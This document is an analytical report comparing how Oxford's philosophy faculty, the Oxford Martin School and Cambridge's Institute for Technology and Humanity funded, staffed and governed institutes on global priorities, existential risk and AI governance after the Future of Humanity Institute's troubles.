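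The job was designed to fit an economist's career. It had no teaching load, and the fellow had to spend only half of their time on the institute's agenda. The institute also invited applications from people who were seeking permanent jobs elsewhere and might come for a year or two first. More junior economists could come for one or two years before a doctorate, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020). The institute's closing page lists 14 places these researchers went on to, including MIT, Stanford and two at Chicago.

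The arrangement did not fully solve FHI's problem. "Senior" meant an experienced postdoctoral researcher on a fixed term, so an economist who wanted a permanent job still had to leave. But the other department was involved in the post from the start and could judge candidates by its own standards.

The institute's research was also easier for a philosophy faculty to value. The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists staff papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the most prestigious philosophy journals. Some of these papers criticize the case for work on existential risk. In one, David Thorstad argues that common calculations of that work's value contain mistakes. Other staff wrote about AI, including Elliott Thornley, who studied how to design AI agents that do not resist being shut down. The institute also ran 20 academic workshops and two annual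 lectures named after the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson.

Outside philosophy, the Global Priorities Institute had less depth than its description as a center for three disciplines suggests. The papers on its list from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two leading economics journals, came from affiliates at other universities. One staff member, Lucius Caviola, wrote or co-wrote all of the psychology papers. The institute did have interdisciplinary reach, but much of it came through visitors and affiliates whom Oxford did not employ. It reported hosting four senior visitors in economics and four in philosophy in one year, all remotely.

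### Hiring and fundraising during the freeze

The former employee who joined FHI in October 2021 wrote on a forum that the Global Priorities Institute had kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. Another commenter replied that the institute could do so only because the Forethought Foundation helped it get around the faculty. The former employee doubted this because they believed that most or all of the institute's staff worked for the university.

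Job advertisements support the former employee's account. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) offers a four-year post in the Faculty of Philosophy, and the institute's *Post Doctoral Research Fellow* invites applications for three more philosophy jobs starting in September 2022. These advertisements don't show that the posts were filled, but FHI's scholars program had tried to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 and could not.

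FHI also could not raise money during the freeze. Yet in June 2021, well into it, Open Philanthropy recommended £2.39 million over four years for the Global Priorities Institute and sent the money through the university. Oxford was therefore willing to take a large grant from FHI's main donor for another institute in the same faculty.

This makes it hard to blame the freeze on a general reluctance to take philanthropic money. A shortage of administrators is still a possible cause, since a faculty office might have enough staff for one smaller institute but not for both. But a shortage would explain only why the faculty had to choose, not why it chose against FHI.

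### Seven years of term grants

The institute started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a commitment of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists its first grant as £2.41 million over five years, including a supplement from August 2019. The grant was meant to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, visitors, seminars and a larger office. Five more awards followed.

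| Date | Amount | Period or purpose | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.1 million | Five years | Americans for Oxford, a US charity |
| April 2020 | $3.3 million | More research fellows | University of Oxford |
| June 2021 | $3.3 million | Four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | $2.3 million | Two years | Not stated |
| February 2023 | $2.5 million | Operating costs | Effective Ventures |
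| October 2023 | $3.1 million | Operating costs | Effective Ventures and the university |

These total about $17.6 million. With the private pledges, the institute had about £2 million a year over its lifetime, less than half of what FHI's 2018 grant offered at its maximum. The way the money reached the institute also changed. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy sent an entire award for operating costs through an outside charity, and in October it split another between that charity and the university. Researchers on faculty contracts still depended on the faculty, but the institute could pay some of its costs without using a university account.

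All of this was temporary grant money. Open Philanthropy stated in its descriptions of both the 2018 and 2020 awards that the research fellows would be "non-tenured". An endowment would have produced a smaller institute that could last. If a donor had given the whole $17.6 million at the start and the university had paid out 4% a year, the institute would have had about $700,000 a year, enough for seven or eight researchers at £70,000 each, with nothing left for overhead.

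### A closure without a published reason

In November 2024 Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable organization that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and called it "more academically legible" than FHI. The institute closed eight months later.

Nobody appears to have publicly explained why the institute closed. On its closing page, the institute lists its achievements and expects interested researchers to continue parts of the work, but gives no reason for the decision. Eva Vivalt, its second director, had earlier acknowledged that funding was harder to get than before, but Vivalt was explaining changes to the research program and disputed a suggestion that lack of money had driven them. By then Vivalt had resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales was due to take over as acting director. None of this establishes whether the faculty, the funders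 or the institute itself decided to close it.

Some of the research has since moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), which has set up a Global Priorities Research Group under Andreas Mogensen. He published many of the Oxford institute's philosophy papers. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two four-year posts, with applications due in November 2026 and an ideal start date of September 2027. As at Oxford, the researchers will spend at least half of their time on an agenda they help set. A research center for the philosophy of natural and social science will host them.

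### Two institutes with lasting posts

The Uehiro Oxford Institute, formerly the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, is older than FHI. A Japanese charity, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, has supported it since the early 2000s and also funded a chair in practical ethics. Julian Savulescu was the first to hold the chair, and Bostrom had learned through him of James Martin's plans to fund research on the future. Savulescu directed the center for about two decades, and it also received fixed-term grants from other funders, including the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. When Savulescu left for Singapore in 2022, Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher with a permanent post at Oxford, took over.

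The Institute for Ethics in AI began with a much larger gift, the £150 million that the American financier Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford for the humanities in 2019. The gift also paid for a new building. John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, became the institute's first director and a professor in the philosophy faculty. Some of its other philosophers, including Carissa Véliz, who works on privacy, are associate professors with college fellowships, the usual form of permanent academic job at Oxford. They teach the faculty's students and would keep their jobs there if the institute lost its funding.

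Both institutes outlasted the Global Priorities Institute. Their work on ethics overlaps with FHI's, but neither exists mainly to study existential risk.

### What differed under one host

| Institute | Fit with philosophy | Main money | Posts | First director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Partial; mostly non-philosophers | Term grants and gifts | Mostly fixed-term | Bostrom, previously a postdoctoral fellow |
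| Global Priorities Institute | Close, with some economics and psychology | Term grants and gifts | Mostly fixed-term | Hilary Greaves, already a permanent member of the faculty |
| Uehiro Oxford Institute | Close | One long-term foundation, plus term grants | A chair and fixed-term posts | Savulescu, holder of the chair |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Close | One very large gift | Permanent and fixed-term posts | Tasioulas, a professor in the faculty |

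How well an institute's work fit the discipline best matches which institutes the hiring freeze affected. The Global Priorities Institute produced the kind of work the faculty already rewarded, and it could keep recruiting, but this fit was not enough to keep it open.

Size is harder to judge. According to the Global Priorities Institute's job description, the faculty had over 150 academic members, about 60 of them in permanent posts. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, fewer than either figure, which does not fit Ough's remark that it had outgrown its host. Its staff turnover did, however, create a lot of work for the faculty office. The Global Priorities Institute had less money to spend and offered many of its researchers four-year contracts. For the same number of people, these come up for renewal between a quarter and a half less often than FHI's two- or three-year contracts.

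The type of funding cannot explain why one institute froze and the other did not, since both relied on term grants, largely from the same donor. Funding type may matter more for how long an institute lasts. The two institutes that depended on term grants have closed, while the two with lasting posts remain open. This pattern is weak because there are only four cases and the reason for one closure is unknown.

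A director's standing includes both rank and relationships. Bostrom and Greaves both became professors, so rank was not the main difference between them. By all accounts, though, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty, while Greaves had taught and worked there for years before founding the Global Priorities Institute. If that relationship had been all that protected the institute, it should have struggled when Greaves stepped down in 2022. The next director, Vivalt, had a permanent job at the University of Toronto, but still planned to strengthen economics and expand into psychology, as described in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. The institute later made a few appointments in psychology and AI.

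Four institutes are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially as the Global Priorities Institute differed from FHI in several of them at once. But the faculty supported the Global Priorities Institute for seven years, including throughout FHI's freeze. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Oxford philosophy would not or could not support an institute of this kind.

The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute does not show that the faculty treated FHI fairly. The faculty would have left that institute alone whether it was singling out FHI out of dislike or responding to years of missing paperwork. According to the former employee, the faculty reviewed FHI in early 2022. The review might help to decide between these explanations, but the faculty has not published it.

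## The Oxford Martin School and its AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin School paid for much of FHI's early work, but the philosophy faculty handled the hiring and accounts. In 2023 the School launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and this time the School employs some of the researchers itself. The Initiative also pays for research posts in the Department of Engineering Science, so it depends on both an umbrella body and a department for its administration.

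### James Martin's gift

According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, James Martin worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about large problems in context. His 2005 gift was for research that would bring disciplines together. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, put it at £60 million ($100 million), less than Ough's figure. Guinnessy also quoted a university press officer who called the new body "a virtual school in a way" because it had no central building. The School now has premises on Broad Street and counts more than 200 researchers in its community, some from outside Oxford.

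In March 2009 Martin offered another $50 million if other donors would match it within a year. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, reported that 30 donors, including the financier George Soros, had each promised at least $1 million, and that the money would fund 19 new projects. Together with the original gift, the new money brought the School's funding to about $200 million in five years. The School therefore had much more freedom than an ordinary research center to start programs without first persuading an outside funder.

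### Governance and the director

The Oxford Martin School counts administratively as a department in the Social Sciences Division, but its Management Committee represents the whole university. The School lists seven members: the heads of all four divisions, the pro-vice-chancellors for research and for innovation, and a professor of environment and public policy. The committee manages the School's overall strategy, oversees its research funding and holds its programs to account for their academic work. An Advisory Council with members from various sectors meets once a year in Oxford to give advice and support.

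FHI had to reach the head of its division through a faculty chair. The School's programs already go before all four division heads, so if a program gets into trouble with a department, the head of that department's division should at least know of the program.

In January 2018 the university announced that Charles Godfray, a population biologist, would be the next director of the School, where he had already led the program on the future of food. The vice-chancellor and Sarah Whatmore, who chaired the Management Committee and headed the Social Sciences Division, praised the choice. The Oxford Martin School (2018) did not say who had made the decision, but it appears to have rested with the central university and the division rather than a single department.

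Godfray was still director in October 2026. The University of Oxford's *Register of interests* (2026) also lists him as a member of Council, the university's main executive body. This gives the School an advocate on Council for now, though his successor may not have a seat.

### How the School chooses programs

Researchers apply to the School with a proposal of no more than two pages. The Management Committee shortlists applicants, asks them for full proposals and aims to choose the winners by the end of June so that work can start in the autumn. According to the School's *Opportunities for research funding* for the 2026 round, the committee asks whether the problem is globally significant, whether the research is of the highest international standard and whether it will make a major difference outside academia. Applicants must also explain why the School, rather than another funder, should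 pay for the work.

The Oxford Martin School (2025) chose only four programs from more than 60 ideas. In October 2026 it announced the next four, on electrification, underground hydrogen, antifungal drugs and the aging of the immune system, and gave each about £1 million. Awards in the round that closes on 27 January 2027 will again run for two to five years and be worth between £250,000 and £1 million.

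Applicants to the School must already have a permanent contract or an Oxford contract that outlasts the project, and every application needs at least two people from different departments. Bostrom, who had a postdoctoral fellowship in 2005, might not have qualified. The School usually pays for 5–20% of each applicant's time, so a program's leaders may spend four days a week or more on other work, most of it for their departments.

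Applications to the Oxford Martin School may pass through a faculty first. On its *Oxford Martin School* page, the Oxford Faculty of Law asks its academics who intend to apply to give notice by 4 January 2027 and to send the faculty a draft before the School's deadline.

### Matching money and the end of a term

The School used to put more emphasis on matching funds. In an earlier call, which the humanities research center TORCH circulated, the School described its funding as "primarily a partnership scheme" and preferred applicants who could find matching funds, although it promised to help them look. The 2026 criteria don't include this preference, but they require applicants to explain how the project would continue after the School's funding ends.

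Applicants therefore have to argue both that ordinary funders would not support the idea and that somebody will support it in a few years. Both can be true, since a risky idea may attract funders once it has produced results. In *Ideas into action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first decade, the founding director compared the School to a "kickstarter" and wrote that many of its early programs had become independently funded institutes. FHI was one of the programs that found other money.

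A program that cannot replace the School's money has to shrink or close. Even a program's leader can be on a short contract. The Agile Initiative's *Job opportunity* advertises a co-director's post at an environmental research program with ties to the School. The contract lasts 12 to 15 months, to January 2027, and could lead to a more senior job if the program secures further funding. Helping to raise that money is a key part of the role.

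### Who employs program staff

A researcher can work under the School's name and with its money but be employed by a university department. The clearest evidence is the University of Oxford's job description *Research Associate on AI Threat Detection*, for a post in a School program that develops ways to detect attacks on AI systems. The employer is the Department of Computer Science, in the science division, and the School appears only as the "funding partner". The researcher works under Sadie Creese, a computer science professor.

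The AI Governance Initiative is partly an exception. The Oxford Martin School's *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative* lists the School as the employing department for the Initiative's first program manager, and Social Sciences as the division. The School has also advertised in its own name for postdoctoral researchers. But the Initiative's newer technical jobs are in Engineering Science.

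| Post | Employer | Source of money | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, AI Threat Detection | Computer Science | Oxford Martin School | To August 2026 |
| Program manager, AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | Not stated | 3 years |
| Postdoctoral researcher in AI and risk | Oxford Martin School | Not stated | 2 years |
| Senior researcher in AI safety | Engineering Science | AI Governance Initiative | 1 year, perhaps 2 |
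| Program officer, technical AI governance | Engineering Science | AI Governance Initiative | 3 years |

The School chose the threat-detection program and pays for it, but the head of another unit signs the contract, as with FHI. A researcher in AI and risk has an employer that exists to support such programs.

### Two directors and a shared office

The Initiative was new in October 2023. The School had launched it alongside programs on net zero emissions and on the metals needed for clean energy. Its directors come from different disciplines. Robert Trager is a social scientist who specializes in international relations and the regulation of the most advanced AI systems, and Maike Osborne is a professor of machine learning. The Initiative's researchers study questions such as what an international agreement on AI should contain, who should be allowed to inspect a company's models, and whether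 computer chips could help inspectors check that countries are keeping to a treaty.

The School provides support with personnel, finance, grants, computing, events and communications, so Trager and Osborne do not have to build their own administration. The program manager runs the Initiative day to day and reports to both Trager and the School's head of administration and finance. Unlike FHI's operations staff, the manager has a formal connection to an office set up to support such programs, so Trager and that office should both learn of problems early.

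The Oxford Martin School's support reduces the number of negotiations with other offices, but the manager's job still includes working closely with finance and administrative staff in Engineering Science, the Department of Politics and International Relations, and the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's public policy school.

Recent hiring gives some idea of how well this works. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the Initiative or its technical program advertised at least six posts. One advertisement, the Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk (Oxford AI Governance Initiative)* (2026), appeared on 4 March, with interviews due in the last week of April. Less than eight weeks from advertisement to interview is a reasonable pace for a university. This excludes any time the School spent approving the post, and the advertisements do not show whether anyone took the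 jobs. But FHI could not advertise at all for most of its last three years.

### A technical program in Engineering Science

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years to create a technical AI governance program within the Initiative. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025), the money is for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty whose technical analysis can support the governance of AI. This work requires knowledge of both the technology and the rules. For example, a government that wants to limit the computing power used to train a model needs a way to measure it, preferably without exposing the developer's secrets.

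The grant comes to about £1.06 million a year, slightly more than the School now gives a program in total. The yearly amount is less than a quarter of the yearly maximum of FHI's 2018 award, so the grant should create less work than that award did for the offices that administer it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Department of Engineering Science host the program together. According to the University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026), the Initiative pays for the officer and the department does the hiring. The officer supports students, helps with grant proposals and organizes events and visits. In September 2026, the department was also hiring a senior researcher to study whether AI systems keep their safety properties when they continue learning after release. That post requires a doctorate in machine learning or a similar field and a record of publishing at the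 field's main conferences, qualifications that an engineering department is well placed to judge.

The two hosts' staff overlap so much that an outsider could easily mistake one host for the other. For example, Fazl Barez, whom the Oxford Martin School calls the Initiative's technical director, leads the technical program and answers inquiries about the senior researcher's job from an engineering email address. The overlap helps researchers work together, but it could make it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

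### Why students and lecturers still need a department

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers studentships but has no doctoral program of its own, so candidates apply directly to Engineering Science or Computer Science, as its *How to Apply?* explains. The departments can therefore reject a student whom the Initiative would support. For the 2026 intake, candidates who also wanted to be considered for departmental funding had to apply by 2 December 2025.

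Once admitted, a student has two supervisors, one who is an engineer or computer scientist and one who works on governance, policy or law. The Initiative oversees the program, and its postdoctoral researchers and affiliated academics provide support, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Why TAIG*. An Oxford doctoral training center for autonomous machines has offered another route, a four-year studentship with a policy supervisor from the Initiative, according to the AIMS CDT's *Fully funded 4 year doctoral studentship*.

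This improves on FHI's arrangement for students in other departments, because the policy side formally takes part in supervision. It is still limited to technical degrees, so a student who wanted to write a law thesis on AI treaties would have to find another route.

Established posts need a department too, because the School funds and supports research rather than teaching. A department also judges candidates by the standards of its own discipline, and other universities respect its judgment. The School's funding rules depend on this division, because they are written for program leaders who already have secure jobs. A postdoctoral researcher at the Initiative who wants a lasting post at Oxford will probably have to persuade a department that work on AI governance counts as good law, politics or computer science.

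### Reach, money and protection

The Initiative seems to span more disciplines than any of the philosophy faculty's institutes did. In spring 2026 it advertised for specialists in risk, law and geopolitics to work at the School.

The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics (AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) offers a fixed-term contract at a fairly junior grade, as is typical. A year earlier, the School was looking for someone to build causal models for AI governance. The Initiative has not yet shown that it can do better than FHI at senior appointments.

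The Initiative has good control over its budget for posts at the School, but less for posts in Engineering Science. At the School, the directors, the program manager and the finance office can plan a post together. To hire an engineer, the Initiative has to work through a department with its own approval process and hiring preferences. Because the grant went to the university, the Initiative also cannot simply take the remaining money elsewhere if it is unhappy with either host.

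Having two hosts gives the Initiative some protection. If Engineering Science stopped hiring for the technical program, as the philosophy faculty did for FHI, the senior researcher's contract would run out within a year or two, and new students would have to go to Computer Science. But the staff at the School would keep their jobs, and the Initiative could try to move some technical posts there. If instead the School withdrew its support, the Initiative would lose its name, its office and the employer of its policy researchers all at once.

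Little is known about how the School would handle a serious dispute. Nobody appears to have published an account of one between the School and a program, or between a program and the department that employs its staff. The School describes the Management Committee's duties but doesn't explain how the committee would settle a dispute. Four division heads sit on the committee, which is encouraging but guarantees little, since the Humanities Division did not end FHI's freeze.

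The School's interest in practical results also affects what a program can safely study. That focus suits the Initiative, which held an official dialogue in New Delhi before the 2026 AI summit there. Its researchers have also told members of Parliament that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) credits the Initiative with shaping debates at the United Nations and in the European Union, Britain and the United States, but it is publicity and does not identify a decision that the research changed. Some of the Initiative's recent papers study how language models behave, which is of no immediate use to a minister, so the School evidently tolerates more basic work. A project on the ethics of the distant future would find it harder to show a path to impact, and the Global Priorities Institute pursued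 that subject for seven years inside a philosophy faculty.

The umbrella body has not offered longer contracts than a faculty either. The Global Priorities Institute advertised four-year research posts, whereas the Initiative's recent advertisements that state a contract length offer researchers one or two years. A senior researcher on a one-year contract may need to start looking for the next job within months of arriving.

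The Initiative's largest known grant comes from Open Philanthropy, which also supported FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. It is unclear how much other money the Initiative has. If the School gave it an ordinary award in 2023, that money will run out by about the end of 2028. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant, counted from the date of the award, ends in March 2029. Unless the School or Open Philanthropy renews its support, or the directors find another funder, the Initiative could lose both sources within a few months of each other.

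## Existential-risk and AI centers at Cambridge

Cambridge's two long-running centers in this field are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), founded in 2016. Both have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023. The Institute teaches its own degrees, which neither FHI nor Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has done. This teaching has led to lectureships at the centers, a few of them permanent.

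### Two centers and a humanities host

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, later a trustee of FHI's supporting charity, founded CSER. In an early job advertisement, CSER said it aimed at "becoming a permanent world-class research centre". More than a decade later, it was still making the case for a permanent director. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* dates the center's founding to 2015, perhaps because it had few paid researchers before then.

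CFI began with much more money, a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. If spread over ten years, the grant would have provided £1 million a year, and the center would have needed to replace that income by about 2026. CFI studies the nature, ethics and social effects of AI, so catastrophic risk is only part of its work. It has partner groups at Imperial College London and at Berkeley.

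The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted both centers in their early years. The University of Cambridge (2000) proposed creating it because the physical sciences already had the Newton Institute for interdisciplinary research, while the humanities and social sciences had nothing on that scale. The School of Arts and Humanities and the School of Humanities and Social Sciences backed the plan.

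CRASSH is independent of every faculty and department. The School of Arts and Humanities administers it, but it works across two Schools. The heads of both sit on its Management Committee, along with professors of economics, geography and cancer prevention. The committee meets once a term. The General Board, the university's main academic committee, appoints some of its members. In the Cambridge University Reporter's *Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences, and Humanities* (2006), the Board announced that it would appoint two more, both from outside the university, and disband a separate policy committee.

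A host like CRASSH suits a new center that fits no discipline, because it doesn't have to judge a researcher on volcanic risk, for example, by the standards of philosophy. Its weakness is that nearly all the directors and deputies it lists are professors or lecturers in other subjects, so it could probably offer a center rooms and administrative help more easily than academic careers. It has continued to host centers with outside funding, including the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*.

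### Three centers in one School

On 21 November 2023 the university grouped CSER and CFI with the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes the three centers as "under one banner". CHIA builds AI systems as well as studying them. One of its doctoral students was working on algorithms that let people with severe physical disabilities type by moving their eyes. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at CFI, became the Institute's director.

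The Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself a home for the centers and an "umbrella structure", and said that they would continue their own work. It spans the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences, medicine and engineering, but it belongs to a single School, Arts and Humanities. The School's ten other members are CRASSH, the Language Centre and eight faculties, including Classics, Divinity, Music and Philosophy. An epidemiologist at CSER therefore works in a different School from most of Cambridge's biologists and engineers.

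This is still a better position than FHI had. The Institute is on the same level as the philosophy faculty, so its requests go directly to the School, not through a faculty chair who might have a low opinion of its research. At Oxford, it would be like a department of the Humanities Division.

The Oxford Martin School has a broader base, since the heads of all four Oxford divisions sit on its committee. The Institute's Executive Management Board includes CSER's director, but it is unclear whether it includes anyone from another School. On paper, the centers may therefore have moved from a host with two Schools on its committee to one tied more closely to a single School. The practical change was probably smaller, because Arts and Humanities already handled CRASSH's administration.

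The Institute is also small compared with the School above it. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) puts the Institute's spending at about £6 million a year, while the School has an annual budget of over £45 million and more than 700 staff. If the two sums cover the same kinds of spending, the Institute accounts for at most 13%, somewhat more than an average member's share of 9%. Its website listed 53 people in 2026, about one for every 13 staff in the School. FHI was never as large as the Institute, but at its peak it had roughly one person for every four academics in the Oxford philosophy faculty. The School is therefore much better able to absorb the Institute than the faculty was to absorb FHI.

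### Appointments, budgets and administration

The university announced Cave's appointment without saying who made it. The School probably had a strong influence on the choice, because its personnel team handled applications when CSER needed a director in 2024 and the Institute's senior administrator reports to the School. By 2026 Cave shared the job with a co-director.

The centers, the Institute and the School share control of money. The centers' leaders are expected to raise funds. CSER wanted a director with a record of winning grants or gifts, and the executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence runs the center day to day and contributes to its funding strategy. The Institute manager oversees financial planning, budgets and grants for all three centers. Above the manager, the Secretary of the School oversees how the School allocates resources and works with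 a finance specialist on plans and budgets, according to the University of Cambridge's *Secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities* (2026).

| Task | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Research agenda and fundraising | Each center's leaders |
| Budgeting and grant management | Institute manager |
| Recruitment and staff management | Institute manager, with the School's personnel team |
| Rooms, safety and committee work | Institute manager |
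| Running degree courses | Center staff, with a coordinator for the whole Institute |
| Dividing resources within the School | School officers and the School's Council |

The Institute mainly took over administration, while the centers kept their names, directors and research programs. This should help with the kind of trouble FHI's operations staff described, because a manager who handles recruitment and grants for three centers learns the procedures and can deal directly with the School's office. A center of a dozen people could hardly afford someone that senior on its own.

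The manager works closely with the Institute's co-directors but reports to the School's Deputy Secretary. In a dispute between a center and the School, the person in charge of the center's budget would therefore answer to the School. This arrangement should make it harder for a center to ignore university rules or to resist a School decision that it thinks is wrong. At the Oxford Martin School, the AI Governance Initiative's program manager reports both to one of its directors and to the School's head of administration.

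It isn't public how the £6 million is divided among the three centers, or whether the School could stop a center from spending a grant it had raised itself. CSER's director does have a seat on the Institute's board and can object there.

Some of the cooperation that the university credits to the Institute predates it. In a 2019 report to its board, CSER announced that Jess Whittlestone, a postdoctoral researcher at CFI, would work with it on AI foresight and ethics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also directs a joint program of the two centers on the risks and governance of advanced AI, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Researchers at neighboring centers can write papers together without a common administrator, but they need more institutional help to create degrees and lasting jobs.

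### Degrees and teaching posts

CFI was the first of the three to teach. It worked with the university's Institute of Continuing Education to set up a master's in AI ethics and society for working professionals, which the university calls the first British master's in the ethics of AI. Students have included lawyers, journalists, health service staff and senior people from large technology companies. In 2023 CFI added a full-time master's in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms.

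The other centers planned their first intakes for October 2025. CSER's course is a master's in global risk and resilience, which the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) calls the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. CHIA planned a master's and a doctorate in human-inspired AI. With its own doctorate, CHIA can admit research students directly, whereas the Oxford initiative must persuade another department to take them. CFI was still planning a doctoral program in early 2025.

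Teaching makes a center's funding and staff more secure. Fees arrive every year for as long as students want the course, whereas a grant has an end date. The university also has to teach the students it admits, so it cannot easily let all of a center's contracts lapse mid-degree. And a lecturer whom students need is easier to justify to a School than a researcher whose topic may stop interesting donors.

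How much fee income reaches the centers is not public. As a hypothetical example, if a center kept £10,000 of each student's fee and an assistant professor cost £60,000 to £75,000 a year (the salary range CSER advertised plus 30% for pension and taxes), the center would need 12 to 15 students a year to fund two assistant professors. That is a realistic class size for a master's course, but a few years of poor student recruitment would leave the center short of money.

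The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new academics to teach on these programs, two at each center. The two at CSER are Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease and health security, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. CHIA has Ariel Goldstein, a cognitive scientist, and Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI. CFI has Dorian Peters, who designs technology for health and wellbeing, and Lucius Caviola, a psychologist formerly at the Global Priorities Institute. At least three of the six already had ties to their centers: Peters had been an associate director at CFI, Marcoci a senior researcher at CSER, and Hammer a CSER affiliate.

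All six have the same rank, assistant professor, but the jobs were not equally secure.

| Center | Post | Contract as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | Two in global risk and resilience | 4 years |
| CSER | A third in the same field, to start by September 2026 | 3 years in the first instance |
| CHIA | Two in human-inspired AI | 4 years in the first instance |
| CFI | Social science of AI | Permanent |
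| CFI and Engineering | Responsible machine learning | Permanent |

According to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*, the CFI post in social science is an established post that lasts until retirement, subject to a five-year probation, and the university opened it because of student demand and plans to expand the courses. By then CFI had been teaching for several years and had growing numbers of applicants, whereas CSER and CHIA had not yet taught anyone. Their four-year posts are closer to a trial, although they are longer than the one- or two-year posts that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative has recently offered its researchers. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* (2024) attributes the time limit on the CHIA posts to the funds available.

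The joint post with Engineering links the Institute to another School. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) lists AI safety among the possible research areas. The new lecturer would teach on Engineering's master's in machine learning and on CFI's ethics courses. Engineering's personnel office ran the search, and candidates had to visit both hosts and give a talk. At FHI, senior appointments across faculties had been nearly impossible. The Cambridge post is more junior than those FHI was trying to fill, but it is permanent and shared by an engineering department and a humanities School, and none of the Oxford institutes is known to have got that far with researchers on AI risk.

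CSER's first two assistant professors may report to a second department, depending on their discipline. This could give an epidemiologist, for instance, some standing with other epidemiologists, but it could also mean satisfying two department heads with different standards for good work.

Teaching takes time away from research. CSER expected its first two assistant professors to design the new curriculum, do most of the teaching and supervise students while also publishing and applying for grants. A third post, advertised in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, should spread the work. The university calls the course "popular" in that listing, but job advertisements are promotional and this one gives no numbers.

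A center funded partly by student fees also depends on what students will pay to learn. Risk management and AI ethics lead to recognizable jobs, but studying a narrow technical question about future AI systems may not. FHI's researchers had no students to consider and could change topics every few years.

### New directors and a tighter budget

CSER had three leaders in less than two years. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until July 2023, when Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over. CSER (2023) said Connelly had led interdisciplinary research on threats to the planet. He left after about a year and a half to become a vice dean at Columbia. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, arrived from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

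The terms of the job help explain the turnover. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) describes a post initially lasting one year, to allow time to argue for a permanent post, "conditional on the success" of the new master's course. The center also asked the director to help secure its "longevity" within the university. Few academics would give up a good permanent job for a one-year contract, so the post suits people who can keep a job elsewhere. Amadae's profile still describes a tenured position in Helsinki, and Connelly could return to Columbia.

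Amadae was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge announced a free textbook, produced jointly by CSER and Helsinki, in *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. The contract has evidently lasted beyond its first year, but it is not public whether the post is now permanent. The master's course was only a few months old when that year ended, which was early to judge its success.

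Cave could not fully run CFI while helping to run the Institute for Technology and Humanity, so the university looked among its own staff for an executive director to cover three days a week for 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*. The Institute's *People* now lists Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director and Cave as its academic director. CHIA also has an executive director, Ramit Debnath.

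The administrators were also changing. The university advertised for a new Secretary of the School in February 2026 and for an Institute manager in June. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings at Oxford had worked because two people got to know each other. The Cambridge centers may have had to build new relationships, in the same year, with two of the officials they most depend on.

Money in the School is tight, though most of the evidence is about the university as a whole. Cambridge's central fund, the Chest, has been in deficit. The School is due to receive £29.2 million from it in 2026–27, which is more than half of the School's budget if that is still around £45 million. The university's job advertisements put the budget at "over £45 million" in both 2024 and 2026. If the budget did stay flat, that would be a cut after inflation, but job advertisements often repeat old numbers.

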